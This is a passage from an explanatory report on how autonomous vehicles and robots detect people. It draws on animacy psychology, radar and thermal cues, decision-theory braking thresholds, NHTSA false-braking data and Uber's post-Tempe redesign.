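The sixth, a position that drifted in a straight line, brought the simulated car closer to other vehicles but did not clearly cause more collisions.

Late information is the most revealing of these errors, because every object in a delayed list can have the right label and have been in the right place a moment before. A test that checks labels image by image would find nothing wrong. A test that checks only whether the software found the object would also miss errors of angle. Detector studies therefore don't usually measure some of the errors that caused crashes in the simulation. The ranking could differ for pedestrians, who move more slowly than vehicles but can change direction within a step.

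*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) examines how long an error lasts. It models a drive as a random sequence of situations, some of which contain a hazard that requires braking. The car may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or overlook it. An overlooked hazard does not always lead to a crash, because the vehicle ahead may speed up again. The car can also crash after detecting a hazard, for instance when another driver cuts in too close.

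The model includes an estimate of how long a hazard goes undetected before the car either detects it or crashes. The researchers' rates, based on their earlier work, convert to averages of 0.8 seconds at high speed on open road, 1.6 seconds at high speed in a junction and 2.9 seconds at low speed in a junction. Even the shortest delay roughly doubles the stopping distance of a car travelling at 54 km/h, the model's dividing line between slow and fast. At that speed, the car covers 12 metres in 0.8 seconds, about the distance it needs to stop under hard braking on a dry road.

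The model covers only collisions between vehicles, and it counts any crash below 54 km/h as minor. That threshold is reasonable for people inside a car with airbags but far too high for pedestrians, whom a car can kill at well below that speed. To apply the model to pedestrians, researchers would have to lower the threshold and measure how long perception systems overlook people, rather than how long they overlook vehicles.

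### Testing robots that have no object list

Error injection works only if the perception system passes a list of objects to the software that controls movement. Like end-to-end driving systems, some newer robots have no such step. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup in the box", and produces the robot's movements directly. If a hand enters the workspace and the arm keeps going, investigators may be unable to tell why.

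A tester can still measure what the robot does, as the IIHS does with cars. The tester would move a dummy hand into the arm's path at a known moment, record how soon the arm slows and how fast it is moving if it makes contact, and then repeat the trials with a box of about the same size. If the arm stops for both, it may be avoiding anything in its way, as presence sensing does. If it stops only for the hand, it has learned to distinguish people from objects to some degree, and may fail when the hand looks unfamiliar.

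The reflective clothing results are a reason to vary the hand's appearance with gloves, long sleeves, tools and different skin tones. The factory accidents also support starting some trials with the hand already among the objects the robot is supposed to pick up, since the man at the pepper plant in Goseong was probably holding the object the machine was meant to detect.

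## Experiments on recognising living things

Drivers can recognise a walking road worker from reflective strips, but two of the three cars in the IIHS clothing experiment did not slow down for those strips. Psychologists have studied for about eighty years which cues make people see something as alive, and a few of those cues might help a machine that has detected an object but cannot label it.

Most of the experiments used drawings, dots or photographs on a screen. They can show that a cue works for human observers, but not how well it would work from a moving car.

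### Moving shapes

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed 34 students a film lasting about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. The psychologists had cut the figures out of cardboard and moved them slightly between exposures. They asked the students to write down what happened.

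Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living things, usually people, though two described birds. Of the students, 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, two men fought over a girl. Heider and Simmel told another 36 students to treat the shapes as people, and 35 of them described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar.

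The shapes had no faces or limbs, so the impression of life must have come from how they moved. But Heider and Simmel had staged the movements as a fight and a chase, so it is hard to tell which features of the motion mattered. Researchers also can't use the written answers to separate what the students saw from the story the students found easiest to tell.

In 2000 Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed observers a single dot that crossed an empty screen and changed speed and direction once. Observers found the dot more lifelike the more sharply it sped up or turned. A follow-up, *motion context and animacy*, replicated this result and added a stationary rectangle. When the dot changed course just as it reached the rectangle, observers tended not to see the change as deliberate, whether or not a real bounce would produce the new path.

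*When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of this research, groups the findings under self-propulsion. Things look alive when they start moving, change speed or turn without anything touching them. They usually do not look alive when they move steadily in one direction or change course after a collision.

Testing for self-propulsion does not reliably identify people in the road. Every car and motorcycle passes the test, and so does a plastic bag in a gusty wind, because a camera cannot record the wind pushing it. A pedestrian who crosses at a constant speed shows almost no sign of self-propulsion after the first step.

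Other cues come from how two objects move in relation to each other. In 2009 Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl showed observers moving discs, one of which, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep". They varied how directly the wolf headed for the sheep. At a setting of 30 degrees, it could stray up to 30 degrees to either side of the direct line. The less direct the pursuit, the harder it was to detect. *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality* later found that people are better at picking out the disc being chased than the one chasing it. When a child runs into the road after a ball, however, a driver needs to notice the chaser. Software that used this cue could also fail if it lost track of either object.

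### Dots on the joints

Living bodies also have a characteristic internal movement, which the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson isolated in 1973. He showed a moving person only as bright spots at the main joints. Ten to twelve spots were enough to give a compelling impression of someone walking, running or dancing.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Up, Down, Right, Left* explains that a few dots at the joints give an observer all the necessary information about a body, but only while they move; in a single frame, they are scattered points.

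In the dark, a pedestrian wearing reflective strips on the limbs and joints looks much like one of Johansson's displays. A detector that worked on a sequence of images could use the swing of the strips to recognise the pedestrian, if it matched each strip from one image to the next.

Observers might recognise a walker by using the dots to reconstruct the shape of a body, or the path of a single dot may already look alive. Troje and Westhoff (2006), in *The Inversion Effect in Biological Motion Perception*, separated these two possibilities by shuffling the dots' positions while keeping each dot's own movement, so that no body shape remained. Observers could still tell whether the walker was facing left or right, but not when the display was upside down.

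Troje and Westhoff traced the effect to the feet. A foot swings forward, lands and stays planted while the body passes over it, and gravity gives that cycle a definite right way up. Dogs and pigeons walk in roughly the same way, so an observer could use the cue to detect many kinds of walking animal without knowing which kind they were seeing. Troje and Westhoff asked in their paper's title whether people have a "life detector". *Life Detection From Biological Motion*, a later review, describes such cues as a general detection system that humans share with other animals.

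A cue in the feet appeals to engineers because feet may be visible when little else is, for instance under a parked van. But a child's head may appear first when she comes out from behind a bumper, and the Cruise car's side camera in San Francisco recorded feet that were not walking.

### Whether people notice living things sooner

Noticing something is different from recognising that it is alive. New, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) proposed the animate monitoring hypothesis in *Category-specific attention for animals reflects ancestral priorities, not expertise*. It holds that people evolved to keep watch on humans and other animals automatically, even when they have no reason to.

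In the experiments, students looked at a photograph that flickered. The screen showed the picture for a quarter of a second, a blank for a quarter of a second, the same picture with one object removed or flipped, and then another blank, repeating this sequence until the student responded. The blanks make even large changes hard to spot. In a third of the trials nothing changed, which discouraged guessing.

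In the first experiment, 30 students detected 90% of the changes to people and animals but only 65% of the changes to plants, tools, buildings and other objects. They took about 3.0 seconds to spot the changes to people and animals, compared with 4.8 seconds for the others. A repeat with 38 students gave nearly the same figures.

In a further experiment, the students detected 91% of the changes to people and animals and 64% of the changes to vehicles. This difference suggests that attention does not depend mainly on practice, because the students had spent years watching traffic and had good reason to. Movement did not explain the difference either, since the students noticed people and animals in still poses as often and as fast as those photographed in motion.

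New and colleagues also turned the photographs upside down, or blurred them, to make the objects hard to recognise while keeping much of their colour and contrast. In the first set of pictures, the students then no longer responded faster to living things. The researchers concluded that the students had been responding to the category and not to some visual quirk of the pictures.

Every target had its own background, which is the weak point of these experiments. Photographers tend to leave space around an elephant, and a change in an open space is easier to find. Hagen and Laeng (2016), in *The Change Detection Advantage for Animals*, expected to confirm the hypothesis with better-controlled pictures. They placed animals and objects on an artificial lawn, then replaced the changing target with one from the other category and kept the rest of the scene the same. In one set of scenes, people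 found animals about 0.23 seconds faster than objects, but after the swap they found objects about 0.28 seconds faster.

Hagen and Laeng then edited the photographs from the vehicle experiment to replace the animals with objects, such as a pram in place of a dog. The table gives the average time that online volunteers took to find a change.

| Version of the animal photographs | Animal photographs (seconds) | Photographs of vehicles and other objects (seconds) |
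|---|---|---|
| Original animals | 2.66 | 4.24 |
| Different animals in the same places | 2.75 | 4.21 |
| Objects in the same places | 2.72 | 4.15 |
| Original animals, all photographs upside down | 3.41 | 4.67 |
| Original animals, all photographs blurred | 3.76 | 4.85 |

The volunteers found a pram about as quickly as the dog it had replaced, so most of the original advantage seems to have come from the photographs. The last two rows also support this, because a large gap remained even when the animals were hard to recognise.

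This is a serious objection, but a smaller effect remains possible. Many of the inserted objects looked out of place, which may have drawn attention to them. In the minority of scenes where the object seemed to fit, volunteers took about 0.2 seconds longer to find it than to find the original animal. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with an advantage for animals of more than half a second. Hagen and Laeng did not replace the people in the photographs, so the finding about people, which matters most for road safety, has not had the same test.

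Results from other tasks are mixed. *Chasing Animals With Split Attention* mostly found no advantage for animals when people track several moving things at once, with effects much smaller than in the 2007 study. *Animals Do Not Induce or Reduce Attentional Blinking* found that people report animals more accurately than objects in a rapid stream of pictures, but that an animal does not change how well they notice the pictures around it.

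People also seem to notice some kinds of animal more readily than others. In *Animate monitoring is not uniform*, Loucks, Reise and colleagues (2023) asked 53 students to find a target among four pictures. The students found mammals faster than objects such as drills and tricycles, but they were no faster with a mixed group that included a crab, a gecko and a centipede. All of these animals move themselves, so self-propulsion alone is not enough to attract attention. In two larger experiments, a picture appeared unexpectedly while people were looking for a word. They noticed insects only slightly more often than objects, and birds and reptiles about as often as mammals.

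Some of the best evidence that animacy itself makes a difference comes from pictures that show one thing upright and another when rotated. In *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, 28 people memorised five such pictures and then had to say which one had changed. They were 3.7 percentage points more accurate when a rabbit became a boot than when it became a dog. The boot and the dog were the same image at different angles, so differences in contrast or outline can't explain the result. The effect is small, and it concerns how people categorise what they see, not whether they would notice an animal in a busy street.

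The dispute matters less for machines because human attention is limited and has to prioritise, while a car's detector normally processes the whole of every image. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the cause is more likely to be the pedestrian's appearance, or a threshold that discarded a weak detection, than the software processing something else instead.

### Mugs shaped like cows

In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) compared people's judgements of pictures with their brain responses and with neural networks' classifications. The pictures showed animals, ordinary objects and objects made to look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug.

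People judging the pictures grouped a mug that looked like a cow with the other objects, and so did the neural networks. But the networks differed from the part of the brain that processes the appearance of objects, where the pattern of activity for the cow mug was much closer to the pattern for a real cow than to the pattern for a plain mug.

Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, used electrodes on the scalp to follow the same process over time. The brain's first response to a lookalike closely resembled its response to an animal. Signals reflecting that the lookalike was an object came later and were weaker. People therefore seem to form a quick first impression that leans towards "animal" and then correct it.

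A conservative default would introduce a similar bias deliberately. Neural networks do not seem to develop one by themselves. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) tried to produce it by training networks to separate animate from inanimate things, making them sensitive to faces and bodies, and encouraging them to rely on shape more than texture. They also tested networks with feedback connections and networks whose visual training drew on language, as in vision-language models. The bias appeared only when they trained networks explicitly on objects that look like animals.

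This suggests that a manufacturer who wants perception software to lean towards "person" will have to build in that preference, through either the training pictures or a rule applied afterwards, because a larger model or one that has learned from text may not acquire it otherwise. The evidence is indirect, because the studies used pictures of animal-shaped objects, not half-hidden pedestrians. The bias would also have a drawback. A network that groups cow mugs with cows might also group shop mannequins with shoppers, and a car that braked for every mannequin would often brake needlessly.

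### Cues a machine can measure

Machines can detect some signs of life that human eyes cannot. Radar can measure leg movement directly, and a thermal camera can record body heat. Software can also look for self-propelled motion in any object's tracking history.

**Gait in radar.** A radar wave that bounces off a moving object comes back at a slightly different frequency. The shift is 2*v*/*λ*, where *v* is the object's speed towards the radar and *λ* is the wavelength, about 3.9 millimetres for a typical car radar. Someone walking straight towards a stationary radar at 1.4 metres per second shifts the wave by about 720 hertz. A planted foot produces no shift, while a foot swinging forward at three times walking pace produces one of about 2,150 hertz, so the echo contains a spread of frequencies that widens and narrows with every step. Engineers call this pattern a micro-Doppler signature.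 A shopping trolley rolling at the same speed returns an echo much closer to a single frequency.

This is a mechanical version of the cue that Troje and Westhoff found in the feet, and it works in complete darkness. But the radar registers only movement towards it or away from it, so the signature is weakest for people crossing the road, who are the people a car is most likely to hit. Suppose a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead of a car and 3 metres to one side, walking straight across the road. Only about a tenth of their speed is directed towards the radar, so the shift from the swinging foot falls to about 215 hertz. A radar that measures for 20 milliseconds can separate speeds about 0.1 metres per second apart. The movement of the feet spans more than 40 of these increments for the pedestrian walking towards the radar, but only about four for the one crossing the road.

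Someone standing still has no gait to measure. Breathing moves the chest by a few millimetres, which a fixed radar can detect at short range, but if the radar is on a moving car, the car's vibration would easily hide this movement.

**Body heat.** A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that surfaces emit, which rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature. Bare skin at 33°C emits about 37% more than a road at 10°C, so a face or hand stands out on a cool night. A thick coat weakens the contrast because its outer surface is close to air temperature. A coat only three degrees warmer than the road emits about 4% more.

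Thermal cameras can also miss people in hot surroundings. Tarmac in summer sun can reach 50°C or more. A person blends in when the tarmac is close to skin temperature, and once it is hotter they appear as a cool shape on a hot background, which software trained on warm figures may not recognise. The same can happen indoors, in a foundry or a bakery. Engines, exhausts and dogs are also warm, so warmth alone does not identify a person.

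The thermal camera's success in Teledyne FLIR's night tests is encouraging, but the tests used only a few cars on a dry track, so they are not enough to estimate how often recognising people by their heat fails.

**Self-propelled motion.** To apply Tremoulet and Feldman's cue, software has to work out from an object's past positions whether it sped up or turned by itself. Estimating acceleration takes at least three positions, and small errors in them have large effects. If the positions *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are a time *t* apart, the estimate is

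*a* = (*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₃)/*t*²

Random errors of about 5 centimetres in each position produce a typical error of √6 × 0.05/*t*² in the estimated acceleration *a*, where *t* is the time between positions. When positions are a tenth of a second apart, the error is about 12 metres per second squared, much larger than the 1.4 of a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and reaches walking pace in one second. When positions are half a second apart, the error drops to about 0.5, and the pedestrian's start becomes detectable.

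Software can do better by using all the positions in between, but it still needs about a second of continuous tracking. In Tempe, Uber's software often erased the tracking history sooner than that.

The table compares these cues with the human outline that camera detectors usually rely on.

| Cue | Tracking history needed | People who may not show it | Other things that show it |
|---|---|---|---|
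| Gait in radar | At least part of a step | Anyone standing, lying or crossing at right angles | Dogs and other walking animals |
| Self-propelled motion | About a second, unbroken | Anyone standing still or walking steadily | Vehicles, animals, other robots |
| Body heat | None | Anyone in heavy clothing or in front of a warm surface | Animals, engines, sunlit metal |
| Human outline | None | Anyone crouching, half hidden or unusually dressed | Mannequins, statues, posters |

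### People who are not moving

Motion cues work least well for people who cannot get out of the way. Someone who has fallen in the road or fainted beside a conveyor does not walk, turn or speed up. The students in the 2007 study noticed still people as readily as moving ones, so observers evidently don't need movement to notice a body they can see clearly. A machine would need heat or shape to find a motionless person, and shape is less reliable when the person's posture is unusual.

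A sign of life should therefore count for more than its absence. In an invented example, half the people near a warehouse robot are standing still, and its radar detects the gait of nine in ten of those who walk, so it detects a gait in 45% of people. It also wrongly detects one in 1% of objects. If an unidentified object is equally likely to be a person or a thing, detecting a gait raises the probability that it is a person from 50% to 98%, while failing to detect one lowers it only to 36%. Any cue that many people fail to show will have a similar effect. It would be dangerous for software to rule people out because such a cue was missing, but software that used the cue only to add caution would lose little in its absence.

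Animacy is also a wider category than personhood. *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour* distinguishes being alive, looking like an animal, being able to move, having agency and being unpredictable. A sleeping worker is alive but not moving. Another robot in the same aisle can move itself and may be unpredictable, but it is not alive. A deer meets all five descriptions, yet the German road traffic code requires much less of a driver towards a deer than towards a pedestrian at a crossing. Gait, warmth or a sudden turn can justify slowing down before the software has classified what it detected, but the car still has to distinguish a person from a deer to determine whether it must give way.

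## When to treat a doubtful object as a person

Suppose a warehouse robot estimates a 36% chance that the shape ahead of it is a person. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has a simple rule for whether the robot should stop. By this rule, under most assumptions, the robot should stop even when the probability is far below 36%. People who accept the rule can still disagree about how bad a needless stop is, and about whether software can estimate such probabilities well enough to apply the rule.

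### The basic rule

Let *p* be the probability that the object is a person and C_false the cost of a needless response. C_miss is the cost of missing a person, meaning the extra harm that follows if the machine carries on instead of responding. Carrying on has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss, and responding has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Responding is therefore the cheaper choice when

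*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold for stopping depends only on how many times worse it is to miss a person than to stop for nothing. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the machine should stop whenever the chance that the object is a person exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. It should therefore stop even for an object that is 99.8% likely to be a cardboard box and 0.2% likely to be a person.

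A threshold this low leads to many needless stops when doubtful objects are common. A robotaxi that meets 40 of them a day, each with a one in 500 chance of being a person, would stop for all 40. Over 25 days, it would stop for two people and 998 things on average. A fleet of 3,000 such cars would make almost 120,000 needless stops a day. Under the rule, these stops are justified because the fleet would also stop for an average of 240 people a day, and missing them would be as bad as 240,000 needless stops. But this calculation counts the hundredth needless stop on a street as no worse than the first, which is doubtful once traffic has backed up and the drivers behind have lost patience.

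The probability that an object is a person, *p*, also depends on where the machine is. An upright blur might be a person one time in 20 outside a school, but one time in 10,000 on a motorway. If hitting a person is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, a car should stop for the blur at the school but not for the one on the motorway. A conservative default that treats every unidentified object as a person ignores this difference and, in effect, assumes that *p* is always above the threshold.

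### The same reasoning in biology

Biologists use the rule to explain why bodies overreact. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, compares defences such as vomiting, coughing and panic to a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast. In his example, an animal hears a noise that a lion might have made. Fleeing costs 100 calories and a lion attack costs 10,000, so the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. (Nesse divides the cost of responding by the cost of the danger because the animal spends the 100 calories whether or not the lion exists. The result is the same rule with the costs defined differently.)

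Nesse concludes that 99% of these responses will be false alarms. That figure is an upper limit, because it applies to the faintest noises worth fleeing from, and louder noises more often come from lions. He also assumes that fleeing always works. If it saved the animal only half the time, the chance of a lion needed to justify fleeing would double to 2%. The threshold for braking is similarly higher when a car would brake too late to avoid most of the harm.

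*Error Management Theory* (Haselton and Buss, 2000) applied the idea to human judgement. It proposed that when one kind of error was more harmful than the other over evolutionary history, natural selection produced a predictable bias towards the less harmful error. Its main example was men's tendency to overestimate women's sexual interest. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) extended the theory to many other judgements, including estimates of when an approaching object will hit.

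People may have something close to a conservative default for detecting agents, meaning things that act by themselves, such as people and predators. As *Religion and Morality* explains, Guthrie argued that mistaking a predator for a tree rustling in the wind was more dangerous for our ancestors than the opposite mistake. If he is right, people would tend to see agents that are not there. Barrett called the supposed mechanism a hyperactive agency detection device, and some researchers think it helps explain belief in gods and ghosts.

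Critics of these theories argue that caution does not require a false belief. McKay and Efferson distinguish bias in what people do from bias in what they believe. A walker who correctly thinks a long dark shape is probably a stick can still step around it in case it is a snake.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) tested the two kinds of bias against each other with 670 people, who guessed for money whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red came up a third of the time. In some sessions, guessing wrong cost twice as much when the state was red, and people in those sessions guessed red much more often. In others, the instructions described the payments under red as rewards and punishments that someone was handing out. The researchers hoped this would trigger agency detection, but it had no detectable effect.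 The result does not rule out the proposed mechanism, because a change of wording is a weaker cue than a physical sign of an agent, such as a rustle in the bushes.

Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, ran a more direct test. They showed moving dots like Johansson's, hidden among stray dots, to 74 people and asked them whether each display contained a walker. Adding stray dots made people more inclined to answer "no", whereas a hyperactive detector should report more walkers as the display gets harder to read. People also answered "yes" more readily when told that 75% of displays contained a walker than when told that 25% did. Missing a walker on a laboratory screen has no consequences, though, so people might behave differently on a dark street.

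The distinction between belief and choice is useful to engineers, whether or not it holds for people. It is better to keep the estimated probability that an object is a person accurate, and have the planner respond at a low threshold, than to train the perception software to overstate that probability, because other parts of the software, such as path prediction, may use the same number. If the perception software and the planner are both biased towards caution, it also becomes hard to work out how cautious the car is overall.

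### Acting early and gently

Nesse and his colleagues have also used the example of an impala that hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not loud enough for the impala to be sure it is a lion. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* retells the story and notes that, with enough time, the impala could investigate before deciding what to do. Panic is useful because the impala may not have that time. A car that detects something 100 metres ahead usually does, and it can slow down while it gathers more evidence.

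A mild response changes the calculation because it does so little harm when needless. The figures in this table are invented and measure harm relative to one needless hard stop. They are based on the assumption that slowing gently prevents 90% of the harm to a person, mainly by leaving the car enough room to stop later.

| Response | Cost if the object is a person | Cost if it is a thing |
|---|---|---|
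| Carry on | 1,000 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 100 | 0.05 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 1 |

If the car can choose only between the first and last rows, it should brake hard whenever the probability that the object is a person is above 0.1%. If it can also slow gently, it should do so from about 0.006% and brake hard only above about 0.9%. Adding the gentler option therefore lets the car respond to objects that are much less likely to be people, while braking hard for far fewer objects.

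The Tempe crash shows how gently a car can brake if it responds early. A car travelling at speed *v* must slow at a steady rate of *v*²/(2*d*) to stop within a distance *d*. The speeds in the NTSB's published log give the distance left at each moment, and the formula then gives the braking needed to stop just short of the woman. The last column allows for 0.4 seconds of processing before the brakes act.

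| Seconds before impact | Label | Speed (m/s) | Distance left (m) | Braking needed (m/s²) | With 0.4 s delay (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | 19.9 | 102 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | 19.9 | 50 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | 19.3 | 22 | 8.4 | 12.8 |

At 5.2 seconds before impact, the car needed to brake only about as hard as a driver slowing for a traffic light. By 1.2 seconds, it needed to brake harder than Uber's braking limit of 7 m/s², and with the delay, harder than the road surface allowed, which was about 9 m/s².

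The calculation assumes that braking reaches full strength at once, but Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second. With that limit and the processing delay included, a car that responded at 2.6 seconds would have needed almost exactly 7 m/s², so this was about the last moment it could respond and still stop in time within Uber's limits. But the calculation also requires a complete stop, and the woman might have walked clear of a car that only slowed down, as she did in most of Volvo's simulations.

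Braking for a harmless object at 5.2 seconds would have delayed the car only slightly. If the car had braked at 2 m/s² for two seconds, found that the object was harmless and sped up again at the same rate, it would have slowed from 45 to 36 mph and lost about 8 metres, a delay of 0.4 seconds.

### What false alarms cost

Needless braking can still injure people, usually because someone runs into the car from behind. NHTSA has opened several investigations into it. The figures below come from the agency's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) for Cruise, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) for Tesla, *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) for Daimler's trucks, and its notice on Honda. The number of Hondas comes from Quartz's *U.S. auto safety regulators expand probe into Honda Accord and CR-V vehicles*.

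| Vehicles | Number covered | Reports or events | Crashes | Incidents with injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 1,194 | 7,632 hard-braking events | 10 | 4 |
| Zoox vehicles | 258 | 4 collisions | 4 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | About 25,900 reports | 0 | 0 |
| Daimler trucks | About 250,000 | 347 reports | 24 | 13 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Almost 3 million | 1,294 complaints to NHTSA | 47 | 93 |

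One of the Daimler reports involved a death. Honda has more injury reports than crashes, presumably because sudden braking can hurt the people inside the car. A separate NHTSA inquiry into two other Honda models covers 475 reports and three crashes.

Most of these are allegations, and drivers who crash are more likely to complain than drivers who are only frightened. The totals also don't separate out cars that braked for an imaginary person, since a shadow or a bridge may have set off the brakes. They show the harm needless braking can do, but they can't be used to estimate how much more of it there would be if cars treated doubtful objects as people by default.

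The Zoox collisions are the most difficult cases for anyone who favours caution, because all four involved a vulnerable road user. Zoox (2025) reports in its recall notice that a test vehicle in Las Vegas braked too hard for a cyclist beside it in April 2024, and a motorcycle speeding up to overtake hit it from behind. A similar collision followed in San Francisco four days later. The software had presumably recognised the Las Vegas cyclist correctly but overestimated the danger from the cyclist's path, which put the motorcyclist at as much risk as braking for a mislabelled object would have.

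The Cruise figures provide a rough check on the ratio of 1,000 to 1. Four injury crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one in 1,900. If all the braking was needless, and if missing a person always caused an equally serious injury, the threshold for braking hard would be about 0.05%. But NHTSA counted appropriate braking as well as needless braking. If only a tenth of the events were needless and those caused all four injuries, the threshold would be about 0.5%. Counting delays and discomfort would raise it, and counting the greater severity of most pedestrian injuries would lower it. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 is a reasonable guess for hard braking in city traffic, though it could easily be several times too high or too low.

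Oversensitive protection also fails when people turn it off. According to EE World, people often disable smoke detectors that give repeated nuisance alarms. In VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11687450*, a Tesla owner troubled by false braking asks for a way to turn off automatic emergency braking permanently, because the car turns it back on for each drive. One complaint is not enough to tell how common this is, but a small share of such owners could undo the benefit. Suppose a sensitive system would prevent 90% of collisions with people, but one owner in five disables it. It then prevents 72%, while a less sensitive system that everyone leaves on might prevent 80%.

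Passengers in a robotaxi have no such switch, so other people bear the consequences when it stops. Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that in July 2026 NHTSA told companies it had identified a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders and demanded a solution. Leong (2026) writes in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that the problem puts lives at risk. Texas will require licences and emergency response plans after similar incidents, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

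Some of this has causes other than caution about people. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) attributes Waymo's troubles to situations for which the cars have no script, and a car confused by a fire hose or a police officer's gestures might stop regardless of how it treats doubtful objects. Still, a default that made cars stop more often would probably make them block more streets.

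### How far the objections go

The evidence against braking suddenly for false alarms is much stronger than the evidence against slowing down for them. Tesla drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at motorway speeds, and NHTSA found no collisions among about 25,900 reports. The agency closed the case in June 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard. This result may not fully apply to robotaxis, because their passengers cannot override the car by pressing the accelerator, as the Tesla drivers could.

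Unlike a default that always triggers the same response, the basic rule can also account for the traffic behind the car. If a motorcycle is following closely, a needless hard stop is more dangerous, so the car should either brake hard only at a higher probability that the object is a person, or start slowing earlier. This would have been a sensible way to handle the Las Vegas cyclist.

A company can also improve its perception system instead of moving its threshold. *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* presents a mathematical model that separates these two adjustments, which evolution can also make in animals. In the model, how far to move the threshold depends on how much worse one error is than the other, while how much to invest in telling things apart depends on how bad the two errors are combined. In dense traffic, where needless stops are also harmful,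 a company has less reason to lower its threshold and more reason to buy better sensors.

Software updates seem to have helped. Reports of needless braking in the Teslas fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Some of that decline may reflect fading publicity, because NHTSA noticed that complaints rose after recalls and news stories. Cruise and Zoox also gave the agency data showing less needless braking after their updates. But NHTSA did not report in its summaries whether any of the updates made the cars more likely to miss people, which could offset the benefit of less needless braking.

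A fair comparison must also count the crashes that cautious driving prevents. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that contrasted disrupted emergency responses with the low rate of serious crashes that Waymo reports. Prevented crashes are harder to document than blocked ambulances, which can be filmed.

These replies rescue a conservative default that begins with gentle slowing. They do much less for one that brakes hard at every unidentified object.

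### When stopping is the wrong response

When a machine classifies an object as a possible person, it still needs a safe response, and stopping is not always safe. A car that stops on a railway crossing endangers its passengers, and one that blocks a fire station may endanger people several streets away. A robot arm that freezes while pressing a worker against a conveyor keeps him pinned. A two-legged robot that cuts its power may fall on the person it detected.

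The basic rule covers these cases if C_false reflects how bad it is to stop in that place. If stopping on the crossing is half as bad as hitting a person, the threshold rises from 0.1% to 33%. If the machine has several options, it should weight the possible outcomes of each by their probabilities and choose the one with the lowest expected harm. For a car, this may mean steering away, waiting before the crossing or creeping forward to clear a junction.

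NHTSA found that the danger from a stuck Cruise car also depended heavily on where the car was and whether other drivers could see it. The agency found that none of the stoppages it reviewed had led to a crash or injury, but crash data would not include a patient whose ambulance arrived late.

### Probabilities for unfamiliar people

The rule needs an accurate probability. A classifier is calibrated if, of the objects it gives a 10% chance of being a person, about 10% are people. Neural networks produce scores that look like probabilities but are often too close to 0% or 100%, particularly for objects unlike those in their training pictures. Engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with labelled examples, if they have enough examples of the right kind.

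Scores are difficult to check at a threshold of 0.1%. To confirm that one in a thousand objects with that score is a person, engineers would need about 10,000 such objects to expect ten people among them, and ten is a small sample for estimating a rate. They would need far more objects to check the scores separately for wheelchair users or people carrying ladders.

A score can be well calibrated on average but seriously wrong for one group. Suppose 100,000 objects each receive a score of 0.1%, and exactly 100 of them are people, so the score is correct on average. Suppose also that 150 of the objects are tall shapes with wheels, and that half of these are people pushing bicycles. The true probability that one of those shapes is a person is 50%, or 500 times the score. If the threshold were 0.2%, the car would ignore all 75 people pushing bicycles, and engineers who checked only the average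 would miss the error.

Lowering the threshold helps only if the software gives these people a score above it. Engineers could instead set a floor, so that every solid object in the road counts as at least, say, 1% likely to be a person unless several independent sensors agree that it isn't one. Given the figures in the earlier table, the car would then at least slow down. The software could also treat unstable labels as a warning, whatever the scores; in Tempe, the changing labels alone were a reason to slow down. Neither measure would help with a person whom several sensors steadily and confidently mistook for something else.

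## Safety architectures and how they have performed

A low threshold for braking does not protect a person whom the software never detects or confidently labels a vehicle. Engineers guard against such failures with safety architectures, which arrange sensors, software and brakes so that one component's mistake need not cause a collision. Few have a track record on public roads. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, recorded sensor data or mathematical proofs, each of which omits something that matters on a real street.

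### Uber's redesign

After the Tempe crash Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. By the time it started again, in December 2018, it had changed how its software handled doubtful labels and emergencies. The NTSB describes five changes:

- The software kept an object's tracking history when the label changed.
- It could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk would cross the road.
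- It braked as soon as it detected an emergency, without the one-second pause, and braked hard even if that could only soften the impact.
- Braking could build up four times as fast.
- Volvo's factory emergency braking stayed on.

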